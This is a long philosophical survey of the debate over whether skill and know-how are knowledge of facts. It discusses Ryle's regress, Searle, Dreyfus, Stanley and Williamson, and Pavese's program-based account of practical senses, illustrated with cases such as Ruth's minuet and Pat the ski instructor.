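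Weatherson offers two cases against an intellectualist who might say that a skilled thinker simply knows what is relevant. In the first, Bob is stuck on a puzzle about functions on the rational numbers. He knows that it often helps to restate such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers, and he would say so at once if asked, but the idea doesn't occur to him and he never solves the puzzle. In the second, Alice knows that the money she has already spent on faulty video equipment is no reason to keep it, but she can't stop thinking about that money and takes far too long to buy a replacement. Weatherson thinks that both have the knowledge but lack the skill of using it. He points out that such failures are common, so they are hard to dismiss as rare exceptions.

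Weatherson is less sure that people can have the skill without the knowledge. His example is an economics student, Ross, who picks the right model for an exam question but wrongly believes that its assumptions about perfectly rational agents are literally true. Weatherson thinks that Ross shows skill, but that Ross's belief that the model is relevant is more like a lucky guess than knowledge. He admits that a critic could reasonably deny either point.

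The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a stronger version of this argument, which adds the premise that every intelligent performance manifests know-how. It suggests that intellectualists could distinguish two senses of "manifest". In the first, know-how guides the performance. In the second, the performance is only evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. The regress restarts only in the first sense. This reply blocks the stronger version, but it doesn't explain what made it smart of Suzy to think of Jack.

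Weatherson argues only that intellectual skill isn't identical with any piece of propositional knowledge, and he suspects that people usually acquire such skill by learning many facts. He draws no conclusion about know-how. He also allows that someone facing a simple game could consider every option without any particular skill. His argument therefore supports the competence claim for people who have more options than they have time to consider, as people usually do, but it doesn't show that every possible agent needs a competence.

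### Ways of doing the same thing

Small thinks Ginet's example of opening a door also leaves something unexplained. A woman may know that she could open a door by turning the knob, kicking it or ordering a subordinate to do it. Some of these ways would be clever and others stupid, and her knowledge that they would all work doesn't explain why she picks a clever one. Suppose she sensibly decides to turn the knob and push. If she doesn't know her own strength, she may still do this stupidly, ripping off the knob and tearing the door from its hinges.

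An intellectualist could say that the person opening the door knows of a more specific way to do it, such as turning the knob gently. But the more specific these ways are, the more of them she has to choose between, which makes her choice harder to explain. If they are less specific, more depends on how she carries them out. Small adds that a way of doing something is always general, whereas an action is a particular event with all its details. He doubts that thinking of the way under a practical mode of presentation could supply those details.

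The argument can be extended from knowledge to inner causes of any kind, including intentions and mental images:

1. Whenever someone does something intelligently, a mental state of hers specifies what she does and makes it intelligent by causing it.
2. A mental state that specifies an action leaves open the exact way in which she does it.
3. The way in which she does it is also an exercise of her intelligence.

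Ruth's intention to play the minuet doesn't specify how to play the repeat. She plays it more quietly, which is part of playing it well, so a second state must specify that. But the second state doesn't specify how to make the repeat quieter. She lightens her left hand and keeps the melody clear, so a third state must specify doing that.

Stanley and Williamson's restriction doesn't block this argument. The further state has to account for Ruth's quiet playing itself, and she plays quietly on purpose. The argument doesn't posit a separate act of choosing or applying that she might perform unintentionally. Premise 3 also doesn't have to cover every detail of an action. A woman who runs up a hill also sweats, and nobody thinks her sweating is an exercise of intelligence.

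A critic may doubt that the series goes on forever, because after enough steps any remaining differences in how Ruth moves will be too small to matter. But even if the series is finite, her mental states would have to specify her movements down to the smallest detail that matters. People's intentions don't seem to be that detailed; Ruth, for example, never decided how fast her fourth finger should fall.

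Her motor system does settle such things, so the series might seem to end naturally with its specifications. The objection is that these are subpersonal, meaning they belong to a system within Ruth and are not states of hers in the way that her beliefs and intentions are. A subpersonal system also keeps her body at a stable temperature, and we don't credit her with solving that problem. Small makes a similar point with Frankfurt's example of pupils that widen in fading light. A mechanism guides this movement, but the person doesn't widen her pupils. By contrast, when someone picks her way over rough ground, the walker herself seems to work out where to put her feet.

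These examples show that a mechanism can fix the details of a movement without making the movement an exercise of the person's intelligence, but they don't show that the motor system is such a mechanism. Ruth's intentions set the motor system's goals, practice changes it, and she can alter what it does by attending to her left hand. Her pupils hardly respond to her intentions. Mental arithmetic also depends on processes she can't report, but she is the one who does the sum. Motor specifications could therefore end the regress, if someone can explain how Ruth's intention directs them. Small thinks that Stanley has no such explanation and is using a metaphor when he says knowledge "guides" skilled movement.

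Philosophers who accept the regress can instead give up premise 1. Michael Thompson explains a smaller action by a larger one. A cook breaks eggs because she is making an omelette, and Davidson's driver likewise raises his arm because he is signalling. Ruth's intelligence would then be in her playing, as Ryle thought, and wouldn't have to come from an earlier state. A causal theorist will still want to know what makes it true that the cook is making an omelette when she has so far broken only one egg.

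Those who want to keep inner causes and reject premise 3 can fall back on the claim that the motor system handles the details and Ruth gets credit for them indirectly, because she trained it. Those who press the regress can concede that this position is workable, but they will object that it credits her for her practice and not directly for what she is doing now. The position also has trouble with Nora, who can play the minuet at only one speed. She too worked hard to make her mechanisms reliable, so by this standard she deserves as much credit as Ruth. A defender can reply that Ruth trained hers to adjust to circumstances. But then the capacity to adjust distinguishes the two players, and it would do so even if Ruth had been born with it.

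### What the regress leaves open about training

The version of Ryle's argument about ways of acting is the best support for the competence claim. It applies to every kind of goal representation, and if it works, making the goal more detailed will never be enough on its own. It supports a claim about intelligent action, so it has little bearing on simply flexing a finger. It also doesn't rule out that the competence consists of motor representations.

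No version of the argument has a premise about how the agent acquired the ability. Carroll's pupil needs to be able to infer, but the argument works the same whether people learn to do this or are born able to. Ryle did think that skills need training, but for separate reasons. He held that people can be instructed in truths but only "disciplined in methods". In 1949 he also tried to explain why a soldier who obediently fixes his bayonet is applying his mind and a migrating bird is not. Part of his answer was that the soldier has learned some lessons and not forgotten them. Small is doubtful that this can be the whole answer, because someone may use reason in acquiring a capacity but not in exercising it. For example, the soldier could have learned the movement with great care and now perform it while thinking about something else.

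## The view that every intention rests on trained capacities

Ryle's regress gives no role to training, but the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that a thought of the form "I shall now do A" leads someone to do A because other people have trained her to respond to such thoughts that way. A child learns to say "red" when she sees something red, and to go from "it's raining" to "the washing will get wet". She also learns to follow "I'll put my hand up now" by putting her hand up, and later she can do this without saying the words aloud.

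On this view, the child can't understand the thought "I shall now put my hand up" before she has learned to act on it. If the words ran through her head but she had no tendency to put her hand up, she wouldn't really be thinking that thought. Sellars can therefore stop a regress like the one in Carroll's story. The child doesn't need a second thought that she should act on the first, just as a sharp pupil doesn't need an extra premise before he can draw a conclusion.

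But learning to act on a thought is different from learning to do what it mentions. Tom has learned to act on his thoughts. He presses D when he thinks "I shall now press D", yet when he thinks "I shall now play the minuet", he only gets started. Sellars explains why intentions tend to produce movement, but not why Ruth's intention produces a whole minuet. His argument for training is also strongest for agents who think in something like sentences. Nobody is born understanding "I shall", but a simpler desire might move an untrained body.

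### Searle's Background

In *The Background*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle argues more generally that every belief, desire or intention has its "conditions of satisfaction" only against a non-representational Background. These conditions are what has to be the case for the belief to be true, the desire fulfilled or the intention carried out. He later described the Background as "a set of capacities that are not part of meaning or intentional content", as quoted in *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019).

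Searle begins by observing that an intention depends on other beliefs and desires. A man can't intend to run for president unless he wants people to vote for him and believes that his country holds elections. Searle calls these connected states the Network. Anyone who tries to list them all soon reaches items that hardly seem to be beliefs, such as that tables resist pressure. The man has probably never considered this, but he shows that he takes it for granted by leaning on tables and putting papers on them.

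Searle argues that writing these items down as further beliefs wouldn't be enough, because a representation doesn't settle how to apply it. The word "open" seems to have one meaning in "open the door", "open your eyes" and "open the wound", but obeying each order takes a quite different act. If a friend asks Ruth to open the piano, she lifts the lid and doesn't unscrew the front. The friend could add "by lifting the lid", but Ruth would still have to understand not to lift it off altogether. Each addition calls for more understanding, so at some point she must simply be able to take an instruction in the right way.

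Searle's best-known example of a Background capacity is skiing. An instructor tells a beginner to lean forward, bend his knees and keep his weight on the downhill ski. The beginner repeats these rules to himself and tries to obey them, and after enough practice he gets down the hill without thinking of them. Searle thought practice had given him bodily abilities that made the rules irrelevant. He rejected the common explanation that the skier has internalised the rules and now follows them unconsciously and faster. An expert responds flexibly to changes in the slope and snow, whereas someone who only obeyed the rules faster would still ski like a beginner.

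The argument about "open" concerns what makes a state an intention to do one thing rather than another, and it applies to every intention. The skiing example, like Tom's failure at the piano, concerns only carrying out an intention, since a beginner can intend to ski to the bottom on his first morning.

### Capacities and unconscious representations

A critic can accept that Ruth and the skier need these capacities and still say that the capacities consist of unconscious representations. Searle replies with the example of his dog Ludwig, who catches tennis balls as they bounce. On the standard computational account, Ludwig unconsciously does a good deal of mathematics about the ball's speed, elasticity and path. Searle compares him with a driver who may follow the rule of keeping left without thinking about it, but who could become conscious of it. Ludwig could never become conscious of his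 supposed equations, so Searle denies that he follows them.

This reply depends on Searle's requirement that a mental state be capable of becoming conscious. Many scientists who study movement don't accept that requirement. They call a state in the motor system a representation if it carries information about, say, the position of a limb and helps control where the limb goes next. Searle's own view of language also makes the requirement awkward. He thinks speaking a language is rule-governed behaviour, yet speakers can't state many of the rules, and it's natural to suppose that they follow them unconsciously. Steiner keeps the idea of background capacities but treats them as representational in a minimal sense.

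Searle's regress argument gives better support for the claim that intentions rest on capacities than for the claim that those capacities are non-representational. If every representation needed another one to interpret it, no representation would ever have a definite content. So an agent must be able to use some representations without interpreting them, but this ability could still involve representations that her motor system uses directly.

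### Experts who respond without representing a goal

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further than Searle. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus 2002) uses two ideas from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that learning and skilful action can be explained without representations in the mind or brain. The first is the "intentional arc", the close connection between an active body and its world. As someone acquires a skill, she becomes disposed to respond to what situations call for, and the situations come to look different to her. The second is the body's tendency towards "maximal grip", a better hold on a situation. People looking at a painting, for example, move to the distance from which they see it best, usually without deciding to.

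Dreyfus supported this with an account of how people acquire skills, which he also used in a 1996 essay, *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a number that his instructor gave him. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as leaving the motorway, and attends to whatever matters for it. A proficient driver on a wet bend feels that he is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or just ease off. The expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator. Dreyfus thought that a driver at this last stage no longer needs to represent a goal or a rule to respond well.

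Searle and Dreyfus therefore disagree about intention itself, although both think that representations can't explain everything an agent does. For Searle, a tennis player mid-rally still has an intention that represents what he is trying to do, which is why hitting the ball into the net counts as a failure. Dreyfus thought that the player could feel a tension between his present position and a better one, and move to reduce it, without representing the better position in advance. Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, says that the two really disagree about the contents of such states, but that the same conflict also appears in Searle's own work.

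Dreyfus's view of experts, even if right, doesn't quite support the competence claim. He holds that an expert's competence can produce action without any representation of a goal. He might still accept that a surgeon's plan to operate works only through her skill, but his account of how her hands move during the operation doesn't explain how the plan moves them.

Alva Noë objects that Dreyfus shares the intellectualist's picture of thought. Dreyfus's favourite example was lightning chess, in which a master has no time to analyse the position before moving. The master can give a reason afterwards, but Dreyfus thought this no more shows that the reason guided the move than finding the fridge light on whenever we look shows that it is always on. Noë replies that this argument works only if reasons must operate through explicit acts of judgement. He thinks the intellectualist assumes this too,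 and so posits hidden judgements behind the expert's move, while Dreyfus finds no judgements there and concludes that the expert acts without thought.

Noë thinks that rules and reasons can affect what a player does without his thinking about them. A baseball player acts under the rules because he has access to them, cares about them and can argue with the umpire. Dreyfus observed that a chess master may be able to justify a move only by pointing to the board and saying that the position demands it. Noë considers this a perfectly good reason and thinks it would be unreasonable to ask for one that made sense away from the board. He also denies that mistakes and confusion interrupt skilled activity. When two people misunderstand each other, they usually keep talking and clear it up, and doing so is part of being good at conversation.

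A defender of Dreyfus can reply that Noë explains why the rules apply to a player but not what makes him move. Noë himself says their influence is normative, not causal. Davidson's Challenge then arises again, since a player may have several good reasons for a move but make it because of only one. Even so, Noë is right that the speed of the move doesn't settle whether thought is involved. Luthra (2013), in *Embodied Rational Agency*, similarly complains that Dreyfus's tradition tends to treat all reasoning as the detached application of rigid rules. If reason also includes understanding a situation and responding to what matters in it, an expert can reason without stopping to deliberate.

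Experts also seem to plan and pay attention while they perform. A top batsman in cricket has less than half a second to hit a ball arriving at about 140 kilometres an hour, yet his stroke can reflect his knowledge of the bowler, the state of the match and the positions of the fielders. If the captain tells him that a draw is now enough, and his next stroke is more cautious, something he learned in words has changed a response that was too fast for deliberation. Dreyfus could say that the batsman plans between balls and stops once the ball is on its way, which may describe how batting feels. But the change in his stroke is hard to explain if the stroke doesn't depend at all on a representation of what he is trying to achieve.

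### Where deliberation stops

Peter Railton, an American moral philosopher, argued in "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (2009) that deliberation and intention must at some point operate without further deliberation. If acting for a reason always required the agent to reflect on the reason and approve it, a regress like Ryle's would follow, because reflecting is also something she can do for good or bad reasons. When Ruth considers whether to play the repeat, she also has to notice which considerations matter, give them some weight and stop when she has thought enough. Deliberating about each of these steps would require her to go through the same steps again. Railton concluded that even careful deliberation relies on a fluent competence, so deliberation can't be what makes every action rational. But a fluent process may still use representations, so his conclusion doesn't support Dreyfus's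 stronger claim.

The regress that leads to basic actions also threatens practical knowledge. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, illustrates it with a Gibson, a Martini with a cocktail onion. Someone may know that she can make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding the onion, but she can act on this knowledge only if she can also act on her knowledge of how to mix a Martini. That might again be knowledge that she can do one thing by doing another. Even infinitely many pieces of such knowledge wouldn't help, because she could act on each only by acting on the next. She must therefore know how to do some things directly.

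Most philosophers of action say that skill supplies this directness. Berent Enç held that once someone intends to tie her shoelace, lower subsystems can carry out the intention without more reasoning. Helen Steward says that when she types, her fingers "just get on with the job by themselves". In Kieran Setiya's example, a pianist at first plays C sharp by moving her fingers in a certain way. Later she simply plays it, and may no longer have any idea how her fingers are moving. Small calls this the default view, in which rational planning rests on skill that is not itself rational.

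Small accepts that planning needs a foundation but rejects the one the default view offers. An intentional action, he argues, must come from the agent, and she must be aware of it as the person doing it, not as a spectator. Suppose you slam your hand on a table, knock over the first in a long row of dominoes, and watch in horror as the rest fall. You knocked them over, but you are as much a spectator of their fall as the friend who set them up. On the default view, an intention to tie a shoelace seems to start the fingers moving much as the slam starts the dominoes falling. The intention contains no information about how to tie the lace, so it can't guide the fingers. Larger actions are made up of smaller ones like this, so the same problem would affect them too. Small is asking for an explanation, and he doesn't claim to prove that the default view could never provide one.

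Luthra has a partial reply. He agrees that non-rational capacities determine the details of a violinist's finger movements. She often can't describe these details, and getting them wrong makes her clumsy rather than foolish. But she can take pride in them, she can properly apologise to the other players when she ruins a passage, and interference with these capacities can excuse her. Luthra argues that such reactions would be out of place if the capacities weren't part of her own control over what she does. This is good evidence that the movements are hers in a way that the falling dominoes are not yours. It doesn't yet explain how she is aware of the movements while she plays, which Small also demands.

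### Small's alternative

Small thinks that a skill has its own structure of means and ends. Someone making a cheese and pickle sandwich can understand and do each step, such as buttering bread or cutting cheese, without knowing anything about sandwiches. A short parallel turn on skis begins, according to a German ski manual, with an "explosive extension of the legs" while the skier leans on the downhill pole. Here Small follows Andrea Kern in arguing that nobody can get a practical grasp of the extension apart from learning to make the turn. A beginner knows the parts first and puts them together stiffly, while an expert knows them through the whole and so can make the turn directly, even though it has parts that serve as means.

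An expert skier shows that she understands the parts of her technique when she uses them for other purposes. She may exaggerate the swing of her legs to show a friend what to do, deliberately press on the wrong ski so that she falls and the friend wins their race, or spend an hour practising the leg extension. Searle thought that a skier's rules became irrelevant with practice, but these examples suggest that an expert keeps some understanding of what the rules described, even if she no longer recites them.

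An objector can say that the skier is deliberating in all three cases, and that when she is simply skiing, her turns have no such structure for her. Small replies that a short parallel turn simply is a turn made by these means, so anyone who intends to make one and knows how needs no further thought to use them. This shows that the turn has a structure, but it's less clear that the skier is aware of all of it as she goes downhill, since she might be able to recover it on request without using it each time. Still, she doesn't have to be aware of every muscle for Small's view to improve on the default one. Her intention can guide the turn if it includes enough understanding of the parts for her to notice when one is going wrong and correct it.

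### Whether these capacities must be trained

Of these philosophers, only Sellars has an argument that requires training. Railton's regress would also stop if people were born able to weigh considerations, and Small's would stop at anything a person can do directly. Searle's Background includes deep, biological capacities as well as local ones, such as ways of opening doors and drinking from bottles. Dreyfus thought that experts acquire their skills through long practice, but in his 1996 essay he also counts the shape and innate capacities of the human body as one kind of embodiment. Luthra says only that people *often* have to acquire the relevant capacities through practice.

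Small comes closest to extending training to simple movements. Raising an arm is a difficult case because anyone can do it directly, and it would be absurd to posit a practice of arm-raising in which people train. Small answers that people seldom raise an arm for its own sake. They reach for books, pick up cups and wave to friends, and the movement differs each time. He thinks people gain control of their bodies by learning to do such things, and that raising an arm "just like that" is an abstraction from them. This is plausible for much of what adults do. But a child learning to reach for a cup must already be moving her arm somehow, so practice may refine control that she first got in some other way.

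## The view that skill is itself knowledge of facts

Ryle, Searle and Dreyfus thought that practice gives people something different in kind from information. Stanley and Williamson denied this in 2001. On their view, Ruth knows how to play the minuet because she knows, of some way of playing it, that it is a way for her to play it. She must also think of that way under a practical mode of presentation, not just as something she has watched or read about.

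If skill is knowledge of facts, the competence claim is less interesting than it looked. Ruth's competence would itself be a representation, so the claim would be only that some representations move the body by way of others. Her ten years of practice would matter only because practice is the usual way to acquire that knowledge.

### The argument from language

Stanley and Williamson's main argument came from linguistics. Someone who knows where to see a film knows an answer to the question "Where can I see a film?", and someone who knows when it starts knows, say, that it starts at six. Barker (2024) explains in *Knowing How and Being Able* how the argument extends this pattern to "how". A person who knows how to pull an espresso knows an answer to the question "How can I pull an espresso?" Her answer may be just "like this", and she needn't be able to put it into words.

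Sentences about knowing how to do something have several readings. "Ruth knows how to play the minuet" can mean that she knows how she herself could play it, how she ought to play it, how anyone could play it, or how anyone ought to play it. Stanley and Williamson meant their account to cover the first reading.

Critics point out that French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and that Russian has a special verb for such knowledge, which never takes a question or a that-clause. They suspect that the English phrase "knows how" has a second meaning unrelated to answering questions. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, replies that the wording may reflect a difference between knowing how people swim and knowing how one could swim oneself, both of which are knowledge of an answer. She also notes that French speakers do need their word for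 "how" to say that someone knows how to treat her clients.

Pavese considers part of this linguistic dispute unsettled and thinks the best case for intellectualism lies elsewhere. Even if the grammatical argument works, it shows only that Ruth's know-how counts as knowing an answer. It doesn't explain what she must be like to know it.

### The pupil who is shown a way to swim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main objection with a pupil at a swimming pool. His instructor points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her, and she is right. He now knows an answer to the question "How could I swim?", but he might still drown if someone threw him into the pool.

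Stanley and Williamson replied that people can know the same fact in different ways. Pavese (2020), in *Practical Representation*, gives the example of seeing that there is a table in front of you and being told so. In Stanley and Williamson's own example, John mistakes a mirror for a window and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. The man is John himself, but John believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire without believing that his own are. Similarly, the pupil thinks of the way of swimming as "that way", while a swimmer thinks of the same way of swimming practically.

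Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, objects that the two cases differ. Philosophers have independent reasons to think that John's two thoughts concern the same fact, but here the dispute is about whether the swimmer's know-how and the pupil's knowledge concern the same fact, and the pupil's failure looks like evidence that they don't. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, rejects Stanley and Williamson's solution but defends them against this objection. Their linguistic argument is meant to supply the independent reason, and Noë doesn't identify a false premise or invalid step in it. So intellectualists are entitled to appeal to practical modes of presentation if they can say what these are.

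In 2011 Stanley considered a reply to the case of a swimming instructor who tells a pupil, "You could swim that way." This may mean that the pupil could do so in his present physical state, or that he could after training, and it is true only in the second sense. Stanley suggested that knowing how to swim requires knowing that one could swim that way in one's present physical state. The pupil can't know this because it is false of him, so on this reply he lacks factual knowledge.

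Glick answers with the example of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she is able to swim. Her physical state has not changed, so she is still able to swim. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the previous day and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. Mary now knows the fact that Stanley's reply requires, but she would still drown.

A defender of Stanley could question whether Mary is still able to swim. Her memories presumably depend on her brain, so losing them may have changed her physical state in a way that matters for swimming. Then what she learns from the recording is false, and she doesn't know it. But on this defence, whether Mary "could" swim would depend on whether she still had her competence. The competence would make the fact true, so it could not simply consist in knowing that fact.

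### What makes a way of thinking practical

Stanley illustrated practical thinking with tool use. A carpenter thinks of her hammering differently from someone watching her. Glick agrees, but asks what is *practical* about the difference, since the carpenter might just be thinking "this" where the observer thinks "that".

It can't be that the carpenter feels the position of her arm, because people who know how to do a calculation need no such feeling, and some people have learned bodily movements without any feedback from their limbs. It also can't be that she knows what hammering is like. Joe learned to wiggle his ears many years ago and no longer remembers the sensation, but he may still know how to do it.

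Glick's more serious worry is that intellectualists may have the explanation backwards. A pianist plays an intricate passage and thinks of what her fingers are doing as "these movements". Later she reads an exact description of them and is surprised. She seems to have had a special way of thinking about the movements, but she could think of them that way only because she could perform them, and she could perform them because she knew how. Her know-how may therefore have made the thought possible. Intellectualists need it to be true that she knows how to play the passage because she has the thought, and Glick found no argument for this in the literature.

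John Koethe raised a related objection in 2002. He suspected that the account, by relying on practical modes of presentation, presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. If thinking of swimming practically just means thinking of it the way people who know how to swim do, the account is circular.

### Programs as a model

Pavese has tried to say what practical thinking is without taking know-how for granted. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she starts from ordinary concepts. The concept of red enables someone to tell red from other colours, so perhaps a practical concept enables someone to do something. She develops this with Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense, which is a way of determining what a word refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses but refer to the same planet. In *Practical Senses* (2015), she finds examples of practical senses in the meanings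 that operational semantics, a branch of computer science, assigns to programs.

A program determines a result by breaking a task into parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, what makes it practical is that the breakdown goes all the way to the primitive operations of the system that runs it, and to the primitive ways in which the system can combine them. Suppose the task is to multiply 3 by 4, and a simple machine can add two numbers, subtract one, check whether a number is zero and repeat a step. The following program will do:

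1. Set the total to 0 and the counter to 4.
2. Add 3 to the total.
3. Subtract 1 from the counter.
4. If the counter is not 0, go back to step 2. Otherwise, give the total.

The total goes from 3 to 6 to 9 to 12, and the machine stops. Now suppose another machine can do everything this one can except add, and can only increase a number by one. An engineer could store the same four lines in its memory, and they would still correctly describe how to multiply, but the machine would stop at line 2. It needs a longer program in which "raise the total by 1" appears three times in place of "add 3". The two programs reach the same answer by different routes, much as two senses can determine the same planet, but only the longer one is a practical sense for the machine that can't add.

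Pavese's account implies that anyone who represents a task practically is able to do it:

1. To represent a task practically, someone must represent all its parts, and how they fit together, through instructions that she is able to execute.
2. Anyone who can execute all the parts, and fit them together as the task requires, can do the whole task.
3. So anyone who represents a task practically can do it.

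This fits Tom well. He can execute each instruction on his list but can't combine them at the right speed, so the list correctly describes the minuet but isn't a practical sense for him. The swimming pupil's instruction to move "like that" fails in the same way.

A case from the philosophers John Bengson and Marc Moffett, which Cath retells, may give a reason to doubt the second premise. Louis, a mathematician, knows a method for finding any digit of π and can apply it, but he can't find a digit so far along that the calculation is beyond any human. He can execute each part of the task but not the whole. Pavese could answer that fitting the parts together includes continuing for long enough, which Louis can't do. That answer protects the premise, but it implies that Louis has no practical representation of the task, even though it is natural to say that he knows how to do it. The case matters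 little for minuets, because they are short.

The account also largely answers Koethe. It mentions abilities, so he was right that it has to include something practical. But these are abilities to do the parts of a task, and a machine can add without being able to multiply. The program gives at least one example of the order of explanation that Glick thought intellectualists needed, since a machine that can already add becomes able to multiply when someone loads the program.

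However, the primitive operations have no further program. If people *know how* to perform their simplest movements, some know-how doesn't consist in representing how a task breaks down into parts. An intellectualist can reply that these abilities are too simple to count as know-how, as adding is for the machine. Either way, the account explains complex competences by simpler ones plus a representation of how to combine them, so it can't fully replace competence with representation.

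### The ski instructor

Pavese's conclusion conflicts with Stanley and Williamson's 2001 claim that a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she can't perform herself. In Bengson and Moffett's later version, Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics. He is an accomplished skier but has never been able to do the stunts.

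Noë predicted that most English speakers wouldn't share Stanley and Williamson's intuition, or that their answers would depend on the details of the story. Bengson, Moffett and Wright then put Pat's story to 190 people, and 81 per cent judged that he knows how to perform the stunts but is unable to perform them. Bengson and Moffett add that if a novice came into the ski lodge and asked who knew how to do the stunts, an employee could answer by pointing to Pat.

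The poll counts against Noë's prediction but not against his explanation of such cases. He distinguishes knowing how something is done, which he accepts is knowledge of facts, from knowing how to do it, which he thinks is an ability. A teacher needs only the first. People who said that Pat knows how may have meant that he knows how one does the stunts, since the sentence allows both readings. By 2011 Stanley had reached a similar view of the ski instructor, saying that she knows how she, or anyone, *ought* to do the stunt, but not how she *could* do it.

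Barker argues that the case can't help the original theory, because that theory requires Pat to know of some way that it is a way *for him* to do the stunts. If he can't do them because his skis have been broken for years, there may be a way for him to do them, but broken skis don't take away his ability, just as lacking a piano doesn't take away Ruth's. If he can't do them because he has severe arthritis, he may well lack the ability, but then there seems to be no way for him to do them, and he knows at most how he could do them if he were healthy. So where Pat has the relevant knowledge, he also has the ability.

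Barker concludes that intellectualists and their opponents should both accept that know-how entails ability. She says that Pavese is the only intellectualist she knows of who does, whereas Cath reports that many philosophers on both sides have endorsed this or something close to it. The number may depend on how broadly one defines ability. Noë, for example, accepts that a pianist who has just lost her arms still has the ability to play, but thinks this becomes less plausible as the years pass, since the parts of her brain that controlled her hands will probably reorganise.

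Pat's case supports the competence claim better than Tom's does. A critic could suspect that Tom's list left something out, but Pat's information is good enough to help his students win medals. If he wanted to do a stunt himself, he would still fail, and more lessons like the ones he gives would not help him.

### Motor control

Levy (2017), in *Embodied savoir-faire*, calls intellectualism "only half right". He holds that know-how typically requires both knowledge of facts and motor representations. These are more than dispositions to behave, since they represent something, and they account for much of what makes a skilled action intelligent. But they aren't propositional, so propositional knowledge alone is not enough for know-how. Ellen Fridland has likewise argued that the theories of Stanley and Williamson have no place for motor control.

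The difficulty extends to practical concepts. People can represent things non-conceptually, that is, without having concepts for them. Ruth can see small differences between shades of blue for which she has no concepts, and her motor system may distinguish forces and timings in the same way. If so, a theory that describes her competence purely in terms of concepts leaves out the finger control she needs to play an even trill.

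Some intellectualists, including Pavese, reply by adding non-conceptual practical representations to their theory. They already accept that perception involves non-conceptual representations as well as concepts, and they say the same is true of action. Like a program, a motor representation is practical because it breaks a task down into the most basic operations a system can perform.

This reply makes intellectualism more realistic, but it concedes most of what Levy argued. Levy thinks the motor representation is a second ingredient in Ruth's know-how, whereas intellectualists still need it to be the way in which she knows a fact. But a motor representation of a trill specifies finger movements, and the fact Ruth is supposed to know is that moving her fingers this way is a way to play the trill. For her to know this fact by means of the motor representation, her thought has to be connected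 to that representation. Some philosophers propose special "executable" concepts of actions to make the connection. Robertson and Hutto (2023), in *Against intellectualism about skill*, examine Pavese's attempt to identify practical modes of presentation with motor representations, and argue that intellectualists face intractable problems in finding a role for such modes. Unless someone can explain the connection, Levy's view is simpler, because it needs both ingredients but doesn't require either to be a form of the other.

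### Skill as a state of knowledge

In *Skills as Knowledge* (2022), Pavese and Beddor defend intellectualism without relying on grammar. They first claim that skilful actions are intentional. Archie, an excellent archer, aims at the bullseye, but his hand slips and the arrow veers off until a gust of wind carries it to the centre. He hits the bullseye neither skilfully nor intentionally. His lack of skill here could be explained by his failure to exercise his usual disposition to hit the bullseye, but that explanation doesn't cover Susie, whose unconscious tapping annoys Joe. She exercises a reliable disposition whenever she annoys him, yet she doesn't annoy him skilfully. Pavese and Beddor's explanation is that she doesn't do it intentionally.

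They also hold that knowledge of the means always guides intentional action, where the means is a sequence of actions that makes success likely enough for the task. It follows that such knowledge guides every skilful action, and they conclude that skill is a state of such knowledge.

Automatic reactions seem to be a counterexample. A basketball player may catch every ball that comes to him without thinking. Pavese and Beddor reply that he probably adjusts his movements to his goals and to what he sees, in which case he is in control and catches the ball intentionally. If he would catch it even when doing so ruined his plans, it is less clear that he is acting skilfully. This capacity to adjust also distinguishes Ruth from Nora, and the account deserves credit for treating it as essential to skill.

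It is harder to believe that the capacity consists in knowing the means. When Archie's hand slips, he knows as much about hitting the bullseye as he did a moment before, but his knowledge fails to guide his hand. If another archer knows the same means but his hand slips twice as often, Archie is more skilled, yet the difference doesn't look like one of knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer's notion of motor acuity would account for it, but they treated acuity as something skill needs in addition to knowledge of facts.

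Other intellectualists, including Stanley and Williamson in their later work, distinguish skill from know-how. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, point out that someone may know how to prune trees without yet being skilled at pruning. Like Ryle, Pavese and Beddor treat the two as the same. This makes their theory simpler, but they must then explain a novice pruner's gradual improvement as a change in what he knows.

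Ryle thought such improvement was an argument against intellectualism. He said that we never speak of someone partly knowing a fact, although we do speak of people partly knowing how to do something. Teachers can impart a truth fairly suddenly, but they have to instil a procedure gradually. Pavese reports the reply that someone who partly knows how to swim knows part of a practical answer to the question of how to swim. This reply works well for a pupil who has learned the leg movements but not the breathing, though less well for Ruth, whose trills may become more even every year even though she learned long ago what to do.

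### What still divides the two sides

Glick counts the claim that know-how doesn't require ability as one of intellectualism's two main tenets. An intellectualist who follows Pavese gives up that claim, and so agrees with Ryle about nearly every case. Both will say that Ruth knows how to play the minuet and that Tom does not. Both can also say that Pat knows how one does the stunts but not how to do them himself.

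Barker thinks the dispute should now be about whether ability is *enough* for know-how. In an example Pavese takes from David Carr, someone can perform arm movements that happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. He is able to perform the poem in semaphore, but he doesn't know how to, because he has no idea that his movements spell it out. Anti-intellectualists can answer that know-how is the ability to do something *intentionally*, and he can't perform the poem intentionally.

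Pavese thinks this ability already involves knowing or believing something about how to do it. She imagines Miriam, blind from birth and brilliant with numbers, who has never heard of chess but learns a set of algebraic rules that happen to translate its rules. When Miriam gains her sight and sees a chessboard, she can match her rules to the pieces in two ways, one of which swaps the roles of the king and queen. She understands both of the resulting games perfectly, but she can't intentionally play chess until someone tells her which one it is.

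Miriam seems to be missing a fact, but telling Tom another fact of that kind wouldn't get him past the second bar. The two cases favour the view that know-how usually requires both information and a capacity to use it. This is close to Levy's position, and some of Ryle's recent followers also allow that the relevant abilities involve knowledge of facts.

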